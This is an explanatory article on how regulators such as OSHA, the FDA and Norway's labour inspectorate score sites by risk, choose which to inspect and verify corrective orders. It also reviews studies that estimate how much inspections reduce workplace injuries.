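# Risk-based inspection and the checking of corrective orders, from workplaces to AI developers

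## How inspection and corrective orders work

Risk-based inspection is a way for a regulator to choose which sites to visit when it cannot visit them all. The regulator estimates how much harm each site is likely to cause and inspects the most dangerous sites more often. If an inspector finds a fault, the regulator can issue a corrective order, a binding instruction to fix the fault by a set date. The regulator must then check whether the firm complied. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from workplace safety, where some inspectorates are more than a century old. Governments that intend to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time, face the same tasks with far fewer firms to watch and much weaker estimates of the danger.

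### The cycle, and one workplace in it

The regulator starts with a register, a list of the sites it is responsible for. It gives each site a risk score, which estimates how much harm the site is likely to cause, based on facts such as its industry, past injuries and past violations. The regulator then uses a selection rule to choose which sites to visit. It may start with the highest scores, or it may sort sites into risk tiers (groups with similar scores or records) and inspect each tier at its own rate. After the visit, the regulator orders the firm to correct any faults, and the firm makes the correction. In the verification step, the regulator or another party checks that the firm made the correction and that it works. The regulator then records the order as closed. In the last step, release, a site that had drawn closer scrutiny because of its faults returns to the ordinary rate of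 visits.

Imagine a metal-stamping shop with 60 employees, regulated by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Two of its workers lost fingertips last year, so its score is high and OSHA selects it for inspection. On 2 March an inspector arrives without notice, finds a press with no guard and tells the manager the same day. The manager could fit a guard that afternoon, and many employers act that quickly. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General audited the citations OSHA issued in fiscal year 2015. Its report, *OSHA Could Do More to Ensure Employers Correct Hazards Identified During Inspections* (2017), found that of the hazards employers corrected, they fixed 31% during the inspection or within 24 hours of the inspector finding them.

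This manager waits, as the law allows, because an employer has no duty to act until a citation, OSHA's form of corrective order, arrives. A supervisor must approve the citation first, and OSHA has up to six months to issue it. For hazards that employers did not fix at once, the auditors found an average of 81 days between inspection and citation. OSHA officials disputed that and put the figure at 48 working days, but gave the auditors nothing to support it. If the shop's citation takes 81 days, it comes on 22 May.

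The citation describes the missing guard and sets a date for abatement, the US term for correcting a cited hazard. Inspectors told the auditors that they choose these dates by professional judgment and in discussion with the employer, and an area director approves them. In this example, the date is 12 June. On 10 June the shop sends in its self-certification, a signed statement that the guard is in place. Because the violation is serious, OSHA also asks for physical proof, so the shop attaches a photograph and a receipt. The area director accepts them and closes the order. If the shop had sent nothing by 12 June, OSHA's procedure would have been to telephone, then send a letter, then issue another citation if nothing came within seven days.

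OSHA has not returned to inspect the press. It has a photograph of a guard taken on a particular day, and whether that is enough proof depends on the stakes and on who sent the photograph.

If the shop has no further injuries, its score falls and it returns to the ordinary tier, but the citation stays on its record. OSHA inspectors must search an employer's history at every inspection, because a second citation for a substantially similar hazard counts as a repeat violation and requires the employer to provide more evidence that it fixed the hazard.

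### Planned and reactive inspections

The visit to the stamping shop was a planned inspection (OSHA calls these "programmed"), which means the regulator chose to make it under a selection rule. A reactive inspection follows a complaint, an accident or a referral from another body. Regulators use risk scores to select planned inspections, but not reactive ones.

Ontario runs its planned inspections as campaigns. The Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Workplace compliance initiatives* lists the campaigns for April 2026 to March 2027, including ones on house-building, retail, farming, noise, and radiation safety in veterinary clinics. Each campaign starts with training and advice from the province's health and safety associations, followed by focused inspections. The ministry announces the sectors in advance but does not notify the individual workplaces it will visit.

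In the United States, federal law sets no regular inspection schedule for most private workplaces. Coal mines are an exception and must be inspected several times a year. WTOP News' *OSHA has 6 inspectors to keep 60,000 West Virginia workplaces safe* (2026) describes a catalyst refinery near Charleston that OSHA cited for safety violations in 2018. No rule required another inspection, and inspectors did not return until after a violent chemical reaction killed two workers there in April 2026.

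Reactive work also has deadlines, which planned work mostly lacks. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports 30,887 complaints in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September. The agency's standard is to answer a complaint with an inspection within five working days or an investigation within one, and it reports meeting that standard 99% of the time. It expects about a quarter of the severe injuries that employers report to lead to an inspection, and it handles the rest without a visit, through what it calls rapid response investigations. According to a note to OSHA's *2019 enforcement summary*, neither these investigations nor complaints settled by telephone or fax count as inspections, so the inspection total understates how much of the agency's effort is reactive. OSHA also warns that lower staffing may raise the reactive share further.

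Congress also limits which workplaces OSHA can choose to inspect. Through a condition on the agency's funding, it bars most planned safety visits to employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates. OSHA may still visit these employers after an employee's complaint, a death or an accident that hospitalizes two or more people, or if it sees imminent danger or a health hazard.

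### Inspecting firms and auditing the regulator

A regulator's inspectors check workplaces, for example whether a machine press has a guard. A public auditor, a government body outside the regulator, checks whether the regulator chose sensible sites, issued its orders in time and had proof of compliance before closing them. Much of the best evidence about inspection comes from these audits, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence about firms.

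The Office of Inspector General in OSHA's parent department audits the agency, and an audit begins with a notice. According to National Law Review's *DOL Inspector General Launches Audit of OSHA’s Workplace Violence Prevention Efforts* (2026), the office told OSHA's head, David Keeling, on 4 November 2026 that it would examine how effectively the agency deals with workplace violence, which it had last reviewed in 2001. Next, the office meets with OSHA to discuss scope and method. The audit imposes no duty on employers, but its findings may change what OSHA later asks of them.

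For the 2017 audit, the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 200 from the 80,825 citations of fiscal year 2015 and checked OSHA's files for proof of correction. In one case, OSHA had cited an employer for exposing workers to impermissible levels of lead. OSHA's inspector asked for proof that the employer had fixed the problem, and the employer sent none, but OSHA still recorded the citation as "Abatement Complete". The auditors could establish that OSHA did not know whether the workers were still exposed to lead, which measures the regulator's knowledge more directly than the danger in the workplace.

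Audits that rely on the regulator's data also repeat its mistakes. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) describes a September 2026 alert in which the inspector general warned that OSHA may have made nearly 500 inspections of small, low-risk employers over 14 months that the funding condition forbids. OSHA checked 27 of the files. Four of the inspections met none of the permitted exceptions, and officials attributed the other 23 to coding errors. The true number of forbidden inspections may therefore be far below 500, but an agency that miscodes its inspections this often also has poor data for choosing where to inspect next.

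### How many sites each inspector has

The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, publishes a yearly count of inspectors and uses it to argue for more. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* gives the 2026 figures as 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or about 7,300 workplaces per inspector. The federation calculates that federal OSHA could visit each workplace it covers once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*, an older summary, lists about 1,850 inspectors and 8 million worksites, or about 4,300 per inspector. Most of the gap between the two ratios comes from the different counts of workplaces, so even the number of workplaces to inspect is uncertain.

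Federal inspectors made 34,696 inspections in fiscal year 2024 and 30,283 in 2025, and OSHA planned 20,855 for 2026. The proposal for 2027 is 22,040, which is 27% below 2025 according to ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts*. States that run their own programmes, covering over 40% of US workers, made another 38,335 inspections in 2025. Federal and state inspectors together made about one inspection that year for every 175 workplaces, based on the AFL-CIO's count of 12 million.

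These figures are not waiting times, because inspections are not spread evenly. More than half of the federal inspections in 2025 were in construction, so a large builder may see inspectors often and an accountant's office may never see one. The figures do show how much depends on the choice of sites. In West Virginia, six inspectors cover roughly 60,000 workplaces and made a little over 300 inspections last year, according to WTOP News.

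Bulgaria's inspectorate made 40,478 inspections between January and October 2026, according to Podtepeto's news report *Над 153 хиляди нарушения на трудовото законодателство са установени* (2026). That is more than federal OSHA made in the whole of fiscal 2025, though the comparison is loose because Bulgarian inspectors also enforce employment law. They found 153,655 violations, nearly four per visit, of which only 81,448 concerned health and safety. They ordered work to stop at 836 sites, machines and installations. Only 792 of the visits, about 2%, concerned accidents. The published totals omit the most useful figure, the number of violations employers have since corrected.

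### Why a firm would comply

Suppose a firm weighs only money. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator detects a violation in a given year, *F* the penalty and *c* the yearly cost of complying. The firm complies when

*p* × *F* > *c*

If the guard costs the stamping shop $5,000 a year in upkeep and slower work, and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $50,000. If inspectors visit once in 191 years, the penalty has to exceed $955,000, even if they never miss a fault. A regulator with a fixed number of visits can raise *p* for the sites it ranks as dangerous only by lowering it for the others.

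This reasoning is behind a current dispute in the United States. Jones Walker's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*, a law firm's note to employers, describes a letter from Democratic senators complaining that OSHA made 20% fewer inspections between April and September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The senators argued that employers have less incentive to comply when substantial fines are unlikely. Keeling replied that the agency aimed to fill 180 vacant inspector posts, and OSHA's leaders have spoken of combining enforcement with help for businesses.

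That reply has some merit, because the formula assumes that a firm knows the rule and knows when it is breaking it. A small employer may know neither, and a larger fine will not teach it the rule. Ontario puts training ahead of inspection for this reason. OSHA wants to make one-to-one assistance part of every inspection, and has asked Congress to move 39 posts and $7.3 million from enforcement to pay for it. The shift is worthwhile only if the advice prevents more harm than the lost enforcement would have prevented.

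The formula also omits reputation. A firm that loses customers or recruits over a citation loses more than *F*. Complying can also prevent injuries, which cost an employer money in lost work and insurance whether or not an inspector visits, so the net cost of complying is often lower than *c*.

The corrective order, however, gives firms a reason to wait. After a visit, the firm must pay for the guard and any fine, but it has kept the money for all the years it went without the guard. Where fines are small, the cheapest course is to do nothing until an inspector comes and then comply promptly. If the regulator accepts a signature as proof of compliance, the firm can sign without installing the guard.

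### A regulator with 1,000 workplaces

A hypothetical regulator must choose which of its 1,000 registered workplaces to inspect. It can make 100 planned inspections a year, so it reaches one site in ten, a far higher share than OSHA does. It has sorted the sites into three risk tiers.

| Risk tier | Workplaces | Serious injuries expected per site per year | Serious injuries expected in the tier |
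|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Medium | 300 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Low | 600 | 0.1 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | | 410 |

The high tier contains a tenth of the workplaces and almost half of the expected injuries. The rest are spread so thinly that a typical low-risk site has one serious injury in ten years.

Assume also that a visit prevents 10% of a site's serious injuries in the following year and has no effect after that. Researchers have found that real inspections reduce injuries, but the 10% is invented, like the rest of this example, and so is the assumption that it is the same in every tier. A visit to a high-risk site then prevents 0.2 serious injuries on average, so the regulator must make five such visits to prevent one.

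## Scoring sites by risk

The regulator with 1,000 workplaces already knew how many serious injuries to expect at each one. A real regulator has to estimate that number, and it uses the estimate to decide which sites its inspectors visit. To build a score, it chooses what to score, which harm to predict, which data to use and how to turn the data into a number.

### What to score, and for which harm

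Most regulators score sites, such as a single factory or warehouse. US employers must keep a separate injury log for each establishment they expect to run for a year or longer, so OSHA receives injury data by site. This works badly for some trades, such as landscaping, where a company has no fixed workplace and OSHA's lists usually show only its head office. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), the directive for its main programme of scoring individual workplaces, tells staff to find out where the crews are working, for example by visiting the office.

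A regulator can also select sites by activity or by the weather. National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026) describes OSHA's April 2026 update to its programme on heat illness. On days when the National Weather Service issues a heat alert, inspectors check randomly chosen workplaces in high-risk industries for heat hazards, regardless of each site's injury record.

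The regulator must also decide which harm to predict. Injuries are easy to count, but they are only part of the harm that work causes. The Center for Progressive Reform's essay *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, by Adam Finkel, a former director of health standards at OSHA, compares about 4,500 deaths a year in US workplace accidents with an estimated 40,000 early deaths from long exposure to toxic substances. If a regulator scores sites on last year's injuries, a plant full of solvent vapour looks safe until its workers fall ill. Some regulators predict violations instead, because inspectors look for them at every visit, but violations range in seriousness from an unguarded press to a missing form.

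### Three methods for one factory

A hypothetical furniture factory has 100 full-time workers. Last year, injuries kept six of them from work or from their normal duties. Inspectors found a serious violation there a few years ago.

The simplest method is a points table. An official rates the likelihood and severity of an injury, each from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings. The factory's saws get a 4 on both, for a score of 16 out of 25. The method needs no injury data, so a regulator can use it for a new industry or for a disaster that has never happened.

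The weakness of this score is that it multiplies likelihood by severity. Suppose a likelihood of 5 means once a month and 1 means once in 50 years, while a severity of 5 means a death and 1 means a small cut. A monthly cut and a death every 50 years then both score 5. The score therefore treats 600 small cuts over 50 years as equal to one death, although nobody deliberately chose that ratio.

Another method is to set a cut-off on a rate that firms report. OSHA uses the DART rate, which counts injuries and illnesses that lead to Days Away from work, Restricted duties or a Transfer to another job:

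DART rate = (number of cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The factory's rate is 6 × 200,000 ÷ 200,000, or 6.0. The stamping shop with 60 employees and two lost fingertips has a rate of 2 × 200,000 ÷ 120,000, or 3.3. If the cut-off is 5, only the factory, of the two, goes on the inspection list.

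Chance has a large effect on these rates. At a site with 20 workers, one injury raises the rate from 0 to 5.0. Even a site with 100 workers that averages three cases a year will have six or more in about one year out of twelve by chance alone.

The regulator can also fit a statistical model to its past inspections. Let *p* be the chance that an inspector finds a serious violation, and let *V* be 1 if the site has had one before and 0 if it has not. A simple model might be:

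ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −2 + 0.2 × DART rate + 0.8 × *V*

These weights are invented. In a real model, a computer finds the weights that best fit thousands of earlier inspections. For the factory, the right-hand side is −2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0, so *p* is 50%. Without the old violation, *p* would be 31%.

The methods react differently if the factory hides half of its injuries:

| Method | Factory reports all six cases | Factory reports three |
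|---|---|---|
| Points table | 16 out of 25 | 16 out of 25 |
| Cut-off at a DART rate of 5 | 6.0, on the list | 3.0, off the list |
| Statistical model | 50% | 35% |

The official never used the injury count, so the points do not change. The model's estimate falls only part of the way because it is also based on the old violation, which the factory cannot hide.

### OSHA's lists

OSHA uses the cut-off method. Its directive took effect on 20 May 2025 and covers workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees. OSHA draws up four lists using Form 300A, a yearly summary of injuries and illnesses that employers send to the agency.

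| List | Which sites are on it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High rate | Sites with an elevated DART rate in 2023 | To reach the sites with the most injuries for their size |
| Rising rate | Sites with at least twice the national private-sector average in 2022 and an increase every year from 2021 to 2023 | To reach sites that are getting worse |
| Low rate | A random sample of sites with low rates in 2023 | To check that the reported data are reliable |
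| Failure to report | A random sample of sites that owed a form for 2023 and sent none | To stop employers from avoiding inspection by not reporting |

For the high-rate list, OSHA sets one cut-off for manufacturing and another for all other industries, because average injury rates vary widely and it wants to target both groups equally. Under a single cut-off, the group with the higher rates would fill most of the list. The same problem can still arise within the second group, where nursing homes, shops and warehouses share a cut-off and the industries with the highest injury rates can take most of the places. The directive does not give either cut-off, so an employer cannot tell from it whether its own rate puts it on the list.

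The rising-rate list can include sites below the cut-off. Suppose the national average in 2022 was 1.8 and a site had rates of 3.0, 3.7 and 4.1 in the three years. The site qualifies even if the cut-off for its industry is 5, because its rate rose each year and 3.7 is more than twice the average.

The low-rate list sends inspectors to sites that OSHA's announcement describes as having rates "markedly below industry averages". A very low rate can mean either a safe workplace or an incomplete log, so a site that appears safe may still be worth inspecting. At sites listed for failing to report, the inspector stops the visit if the employer can show that it sent the form or did not have to.

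Each local office draws sites from its lists at random, in batches of 5 to 50, and must open an inspection at every site in a batch before starting the next. Offices are supposed to work through the whole list, but a regional administrator can authorise fewer inspections. When that happens, a site just above the cut-off has the same chance of a visit as one with three times its rate.

OSHA also removes from the list any site that has had a comprehensive inspection in the past 36 months, unless the site is in the agency's programme for severe violators. It removes members of the Voluntary Protection Programs too, in which OSHA recognises employers with good safety systems.

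Under the previous version of the directive, OSHA made 652 of these inspections between April 2023 and December 2024. It compared them with its other planned inspections outside construction. Inspectors found violations at a larger share of the selected sites and found more violations per visit, but the number of serious violations per visit was about the same. OSHA concludes that the programme uses its resources effectively, but the evidence is thin, because a score meant to find the most dangerous workplaces should also increase the number of serious violations found per visit.

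The programme is also small, with about 390 inspections a year, or roughly 1% of all federal inspections. Heat-related inspections made up 6% of the federal total over the past five years, according to National Law Review.

The 2025 directive moved the data forward by two years and kept the four lists. Fisher Phillips' *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect*, a law firm's note to employers, adds that OSHA deleted its guidance on "record-only" inspections. OSHA's index entry for *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* still listed the 2025 version as current in April 2026. That version expires on 20 May 2027 unless OSHA replaces it sooner. In August 2026, OSHA extended its warehouse programme for five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). Such programmes select sites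 by industry or hazard and run alongside the injury-rate lists.

### Drug plants and Norwegian workplaces

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the plants that make medicines. It once aimed to visit each domestic plant every two years, but since fiscal year 2005 it has ranked plants by a score. FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023), an internal manual from the agency's drug centre, sets out what goes into it. The factors include:

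- the type of site, such as a manufacturer or a packager
- the time since the last inspection
- the plant's record of violations, and the record of its country or region
- inspections by foreign regulators that the FDA trusts
- the number of patients exposed to its products
- warning signs such as recalls and reports of harm
- the product itself, for example whether it has to be sterile

Some of these factors rest on the FDA's data and others on expert judgement, so the model combines a points table with statistics. Staff review the factors and weights every year and test whether the factors correlate with outcomes. Outside academics reviewed the last major revision.

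The FDA's score takes size into account, unlike OSHA's. A DART rate of 6.0 means six cases at a site with 100 workers and 60 at a site with 1,000, but OSHA's cut-off is the same for both. The FDA includes patient exposure, so a plant that supplies millions of people can outrank a small one with the same faults. It also assigns an inspection to any plant that has never had a routine one, whatever its score. The FDA removes plants with the worst inspection results from the routine ranking, and enforcement staff decide when to inspect them again.

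The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority supervises more than 220,000 enterprises. EU-OSHA's *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024), a case study from the EU's workplace safety agency, describes how inspectors combine their own expertise with sources ranging from tip-offs to official reports. The authority has also developed a tool that predicts which companies are high-risk.

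Some of the data behind this work are public. In 2022 Flogard, who works for the inspectorate, and Mengshoel released records of 63,634 Norwegian inspections made between January 2012 and June 2019, in *A Dataset for Efforts Towards Achieving the Sustainable Development Goal*. Each record contains up to 575 facts about the organisation, most of them financial, along with the checklist the inspector used and whether the inspector found any violation, which happened in 74% of the inspections.

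The two researchers then tested how well seven standard machine-learning methods could predict the result. They trained each model on 72% of the records, set its threshold on another 8% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this five times with different splits. They chose the threshold so that each model flagged about half of the inspections as likely to find a violation.

The best model used AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple decision rules. Its AUC, a standard measure of ranking accuracy, was 0.68. Given one inspection that found a violation and one that did not, the model ranks the first higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the inspections the model flagged, 84% had found a violation, compared with 74% of all inspections. The paper describes this gain as a 66% increase in the odds of finding a violation, but a rise from 74% to 84% increases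 the odds by about 84%.

That gain would help an inspectorate that sends people out every day, but it is modest. Going by the paper's figures, about 65% of the inspections the model did not flag had also found violations. The model also gives every violation equal weight, so it cannot distinguish workplaces with deadly hazards from untidy ones. The paper reports no test on later years, although a regulator would have to use past inspections to predict future violations.

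EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* is more positive about the inspectorate's own tool, saying it appears to pick out high-risk companies with "a significant degree of precision". The tool may well be better than the published models. The inspectorate (Arbeidstilsynet in Norwegian) collects better evidence than a yes or no. It has used a system of inspector ratings since 2017 and expanded it in 2023 (Arbeidstilsynet, 2025). After most visits, inspectors can rate how well the site was chosen, how serious the findings were and what priority the site should have for another visit.

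### Firms that hide their injuries

A firm can lower its score by reporting fewer injuries, and many firms underreport them. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance* (2018) examined the rule that employers must tell OSHA within 24 hours if a worker loses a limb or an eye or is hospitalized. A former head of OSHA estimated that employers fail to report perhaps half or more of these injuries. In Massachusetts, health officials found 120 serious amputations in workers' compensation claims, and employers had reported only 38 of them.

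The 24-hour rule is separate from the yearly form that OSHA uses for its lists, but the logs behind the form have gaps too. In a review from 2009 to 2012, OSHA found record-keeping violations at close to half of the sites it inspected. In interviews with employees, the most important causes were fear of reprisal and company schemes that discipline injured workers. Many small and medium-sized firms did not know about the 24-hour rule, so not every employer that failed to report was hiding something.

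To detect under-reporting, a regulator needs a source that the employer does not control, such as compensation claims. However, OSHA officials told the auditors that claims data are not readily available in every state. The auditors surveyed the 26 states with their own programmes. Nine completed the survey, and three of those used compensation claims to look for missing reports. One of the three estimated that less than 25% of reports were missing, and another estimated that about half were.

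Under-reporting does more damage than random error because it steers inspectors away from the firms that do it. If two factories each have six injuries and one reports only three, the inspector visits the one that reported all six. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that OSHA's reliance on injury rates sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, while they miss dangerous firms with low rates. OSHA's random visits to low-rate sites partly address this, if the inspectors talk to workers as well as read the logs.

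Finkel proposes using other agencies' records. His team matched OSHA inspections from 2008 and 2009 with the files of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Judged by the penalties, the conditions OSHA found were more than five times as severe at sites that often broke EPA rules as at sites the EPA had never inspected. Part of that gap may only reflect the kinds of business the EPA visits, since chemical plants and offices differ in more than how well they follow rules. Still, a firm's pollution record, unlike its injury record, does not improve when it fails to log injuries.

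The same problem affects machine learning, because a model trained to predict reported injuries will partly predict which firms report honestly. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in which researchers summarise their own study, argues that agencies such as OSHA could benefit substantially from using machine learning to choose which sites to inspect. Flogard and Mengshoel doubt that injury records are reliable enough to train a model for this purpose.

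### Scores that use old data

OSHA's high-rate list uses injuries from 2023 and can remain in force until May 2027, so a worker's injury in January 2023 could contribute to an inspection more than four years later. By then the firm may have replaced the machine, changed owners or closed. A site that opened in 2024 cannot appear on any of the four lists, because it has no 2023 rate and did not have to file a form for that year.

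Employers submit the form every year, so most of this delay comes from OSHA's choice to keep one set of data for the life of a directive. Local offices need some stability because they must finish each batch before drawing another, but that would not prevent OSHA from updating the data every year.

Inspectors find out that their data are out of date when they arrive at a business that has closed or find only an office. OSHA requires its offices to record why they remove a site from the inspection list, and a rising number of removals is a warning that the data are getting old. FDA inspection staff can ask for the removal of a plant that has closed or no longer makes drugs for the US market, but only after other staff have confirmed the change. A regulator can also test directly for outdated data by ranking its sites on the old data and again on the newest, then counting how many of the original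 top 100 remain in the top 100.

### Models that know only the inspected sites

A model can find patterns only in the records it is given. In Norway those records come from inspections, and the inspectorate usually inspects a site because a risk assessment flagged it. Most inspections are in building and road construction. The 74% violation rate therefore applies to the sites that inspectors chose, and the rate across all 220,000 enterprises could be much lower.

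The bias can also sustain itself. Suppose a regulator has inspected ten of the 500 bakeries on its register, all large and modern, and found a violation at only one. A model trained on these visits gives every bakery a low risk score. Inspectors then stop visiting bakeries, so they collect no new records that could correct the model, however dangerous the other 490 are. Meanwhile, they keep visiting builders and finding violations, which seems to confirm that the model works.

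The usual accuracy test cannot reveal this fault, because the test records also come from inspected sites. The AUC of 0.68 describes how well the Norwegian model ranks the kind of site that inspectors already visit. To learn about other sites, the regulator has to inspect some that its model would not choose, for example by picking them at random, or look for harm that comes to light without an inspection. Finkel's team planned to look for such harm by taking the fatal accidents that OSHA investigated between 2010 and 2012 and checking how many happened at firms it could have inspected in 2008 or 2009 but did not. That check cannot cover firms that are missing from the data altogether.

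The FDA's rule that every new plant gets a visit is a partial remedy, since it guarantees at least one record for each plant. Albania's labour inspectorate uses a machine-learning tool called the Matrix of Intelligence and Risk Assessment (MIRA), which the ILO, the UN's labour agency, helped to develop (ILO, 2025). The inspectorate leaves room for other visits, and about 30% of its visits do not follow the tool's predictions (ILO, 2024). The ILO, reporting on a project it took part in, also says that MIRA predicts undeclared work 30% more accurately than the previous approach. The size of that improvement is hard to judge without knowing how accurate the previous approach was.

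### Are the scores opaque or unfair?

An employer can check a DART rate with a calculator, but not a score from a model that combines hundreds of financial facts. The inspector cannot check that score either, and may not know what to look for at the site. The facts a model uses can also seem unfair. The best Norwegian models relied on a firm's age, its unpaid public fees and its county, among other things. None of these is a safety violation, and a firm cannot change its age.

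The FDA's score raises a simpler version of the same objection. Since a 2022 change in the law, part of a plant's score has depended on the record of other plants in its country or region. *FDA now also assesses Countries and Regions as a Risk Factor*, a comment by the drug-industry training body ECA Academy, notes that the agency had previously looked mainly at the individual site. A careful manufacturer may now be inspected more often because other plants in its country or region have poor records.

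Supporters of scoring reply that relying on inspectors' judgement is worse. In an article on Albania's tool, eTrade for all argues that data reduce subjective bias and make decisions consistent. The consistency argument is sound, since a model gives two identical firms the same score and two inspectors may not. The bias argument is weaker, because the model's training data come from visits that people chose. If inspectors used to concentrate on firms run by immigrants, a model trained on their records can keep directing visits to those firms.

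A risk score is used only to choose which sites to inspect. The inspector must still find a violation before the regulator can order or fine anything, so an innocent firm with a wrong score loses only a few hours (inspections in Norway take one to four). But a group of firms with consistently high scores will be inspected more often, and so will collect more citations than equally careless firms elsewhere. If past violations raise the score, this gap will widen.

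Opacity is easier to fix, because a regulator can limit its model to a handful of facts and tell the inspector which of them raised the score. Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues took a related approach in a field study with Norwegian labour inspections, using machine learning to create checklists that can be explained to their users (*Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*). EU-OSHA concludes that a combination of artificial and human intelligence is likely to work best.

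However, if an agency publishes its exact formula, firms can adjust what they report to avoid inspection. OSHA's directive describes the four lists without the cut-offs, and the FDA's manual gives the factors without their weights. A firm can use either document to argue that the rule is unfair, but not to calculate how much to misreport, such as how many injuries to leave out.

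## Where an inspection prevents the most harm

A regulator that wants to prevent as much harm as possible needs to know how much of a site's expected harm a visit would avert, as well as the site's risk score. This can change which site comes first. Suppose the regulator expects ten injuries at site A over the next five years and six at site B, and a visit would prevent 5% of the injuries at A and 20% of those at B. Visiting A would then prevent an expected 0.5 injuries, while visiting B would prevent 1.2.

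averted harm = expected harm × share of it that a visit prevents

A visit to A prevents 10 × 5% = 0.5 injuries and a visit to B prevents 6 × 20% = 1.2, so B should be visited first, although A is the more dangerous workplace. Perhaps most of A's injuries come from lifting and driving, which one visit does little to change, while B's come from unguarded machines.

A regulator can estimate expected harm from injury records, but not the share of that harm a visit would prevent. In the example of the regulator with 1,000 workplaces, that share was assumed to be 10% everywhere. To replace that assumption with evidence, researchers have to compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones.

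### Inspections by lot in California

Simple comparisons give misleading estimates of how inspections affect injuries. Inspectors often go to a site because of an accident or a complaint, so visited sites have more injuries than unvisited ones and inspections look harmful. Comparing a site before and after its visit makes inspections look too effective, because a site inspected in an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the plan for a later study of OSHA, suggests that such problems explain why earlier studies disagreed so widely.

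Random selection avoids both problems. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California firms that the state's inspectorate had picked at random from high-injury industries with 409 others of the same industry and region, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, relative to the other firms. They found no effect on jobs, sales, credit ratings or survival. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so the result does not depend on the logs employers keep for OSHA.

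The inspectorate selected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from. They could not tell which firms had been eligible but not selected, so they chose the comparison firms themselves. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate in its review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, which has the same title as the study. The department reserves its high rating for well-conducted randomised trials. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit, so the comparison group may include firms that they were told to inspect but skipped.

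### Sites on either side of a cut-off

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, as it ran from 1999 to 2014, allowed a different comparison, between sites with DART rates just above and just below a cut-off. Those above it went on the primary inspection list, and those below it did not. The two groups should be much alike apart from their chance of being inspected. Li and Singleton's 2017 working paper, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (final version 2019), used 154,808 pairs of injury reports, with each pair covering the same site four years apart.

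Planned inspections were 22.7 percentage points more common just above the cut-off than just below it. Dividing the change in injuries at the cut-off by this difference gives an estimated effect of 1.6 fewer DART cases per 100 workers for each inspection, about 20% of the average rate. This implies that the later rate was about 0.36 cases per 100 workers lower just above the cut-off (0.36 ÷ 0.227 = 1.6). In states where the programme did not run, neither inspections nor injuries changed at the cut-off, which makes it less likely that something else caused the drop.

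However, the result is fragile. It is statistically significant for the DART rate, but not for all recorded cases or for cases with days away from work. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections made some injuries mild enough to need only medical treatment. Employers might also have begun to classify cases differently. Summit Consulting used a similar approach with survey data from 2007 alone and found only small and insignificant effects. Li and Singleton found much the same when they limited their own data to that year.

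They also found that an inspection raised the share of sites with no DART cases by about 11 percentage points but made no measurable difference to the share with extremely high DART rates. The sites with the most expected harm may therefore not be the ones that respond best to inspection.

### OSHA's lottery

Johnson, Levine and Toffel, who also conducted the California study, later obtained OSHA's complete lists, including the sites that were not drawn for inspection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker away from work) over five years, a 9% reduction. These figures imply that a typical inspected site would otherwise have had about 27 such injuries in that time.

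The comparison was possible because OSHA's local offices could not visit every site on their lists. Each year OSHA put the roughly 3,500 sites with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Each office entered the number of visits it expected to make, and OSHA's software picked that many sites at random from its part of the list. An office moved to its secondary list only after it had attempted to inspect every site on its primary list.

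Johnson and colleagues used the lists from 2001 to 2010, keeping those from which an office had drawn more than 5% and less than 95% of the sites. After also excluding some sites, such as those inspected recently, they had 6,977 entries that the software had selected and 9,164 that it had not. Some sites appear in more than one year.

Inspectors had visited only 18% of the picked sites by the end of the first calendar year, 73% a year later and 78% after four years. By then they had also visited 28% of the sites that the software had passed over. The researchers therefore first estimated the effect of being picked, whether or not inspectors had visited. Serious injuries fell by 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from almost nothing to about 7%.

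The effect of a visit must be larger than 3.5%, because the two groups' inspection rates differed by only about 50 percentage points on average. Dividing 3.5% by that difference gives 7%. The published estimate of 9% probably differs because of how the researchers handled the timing of visits.

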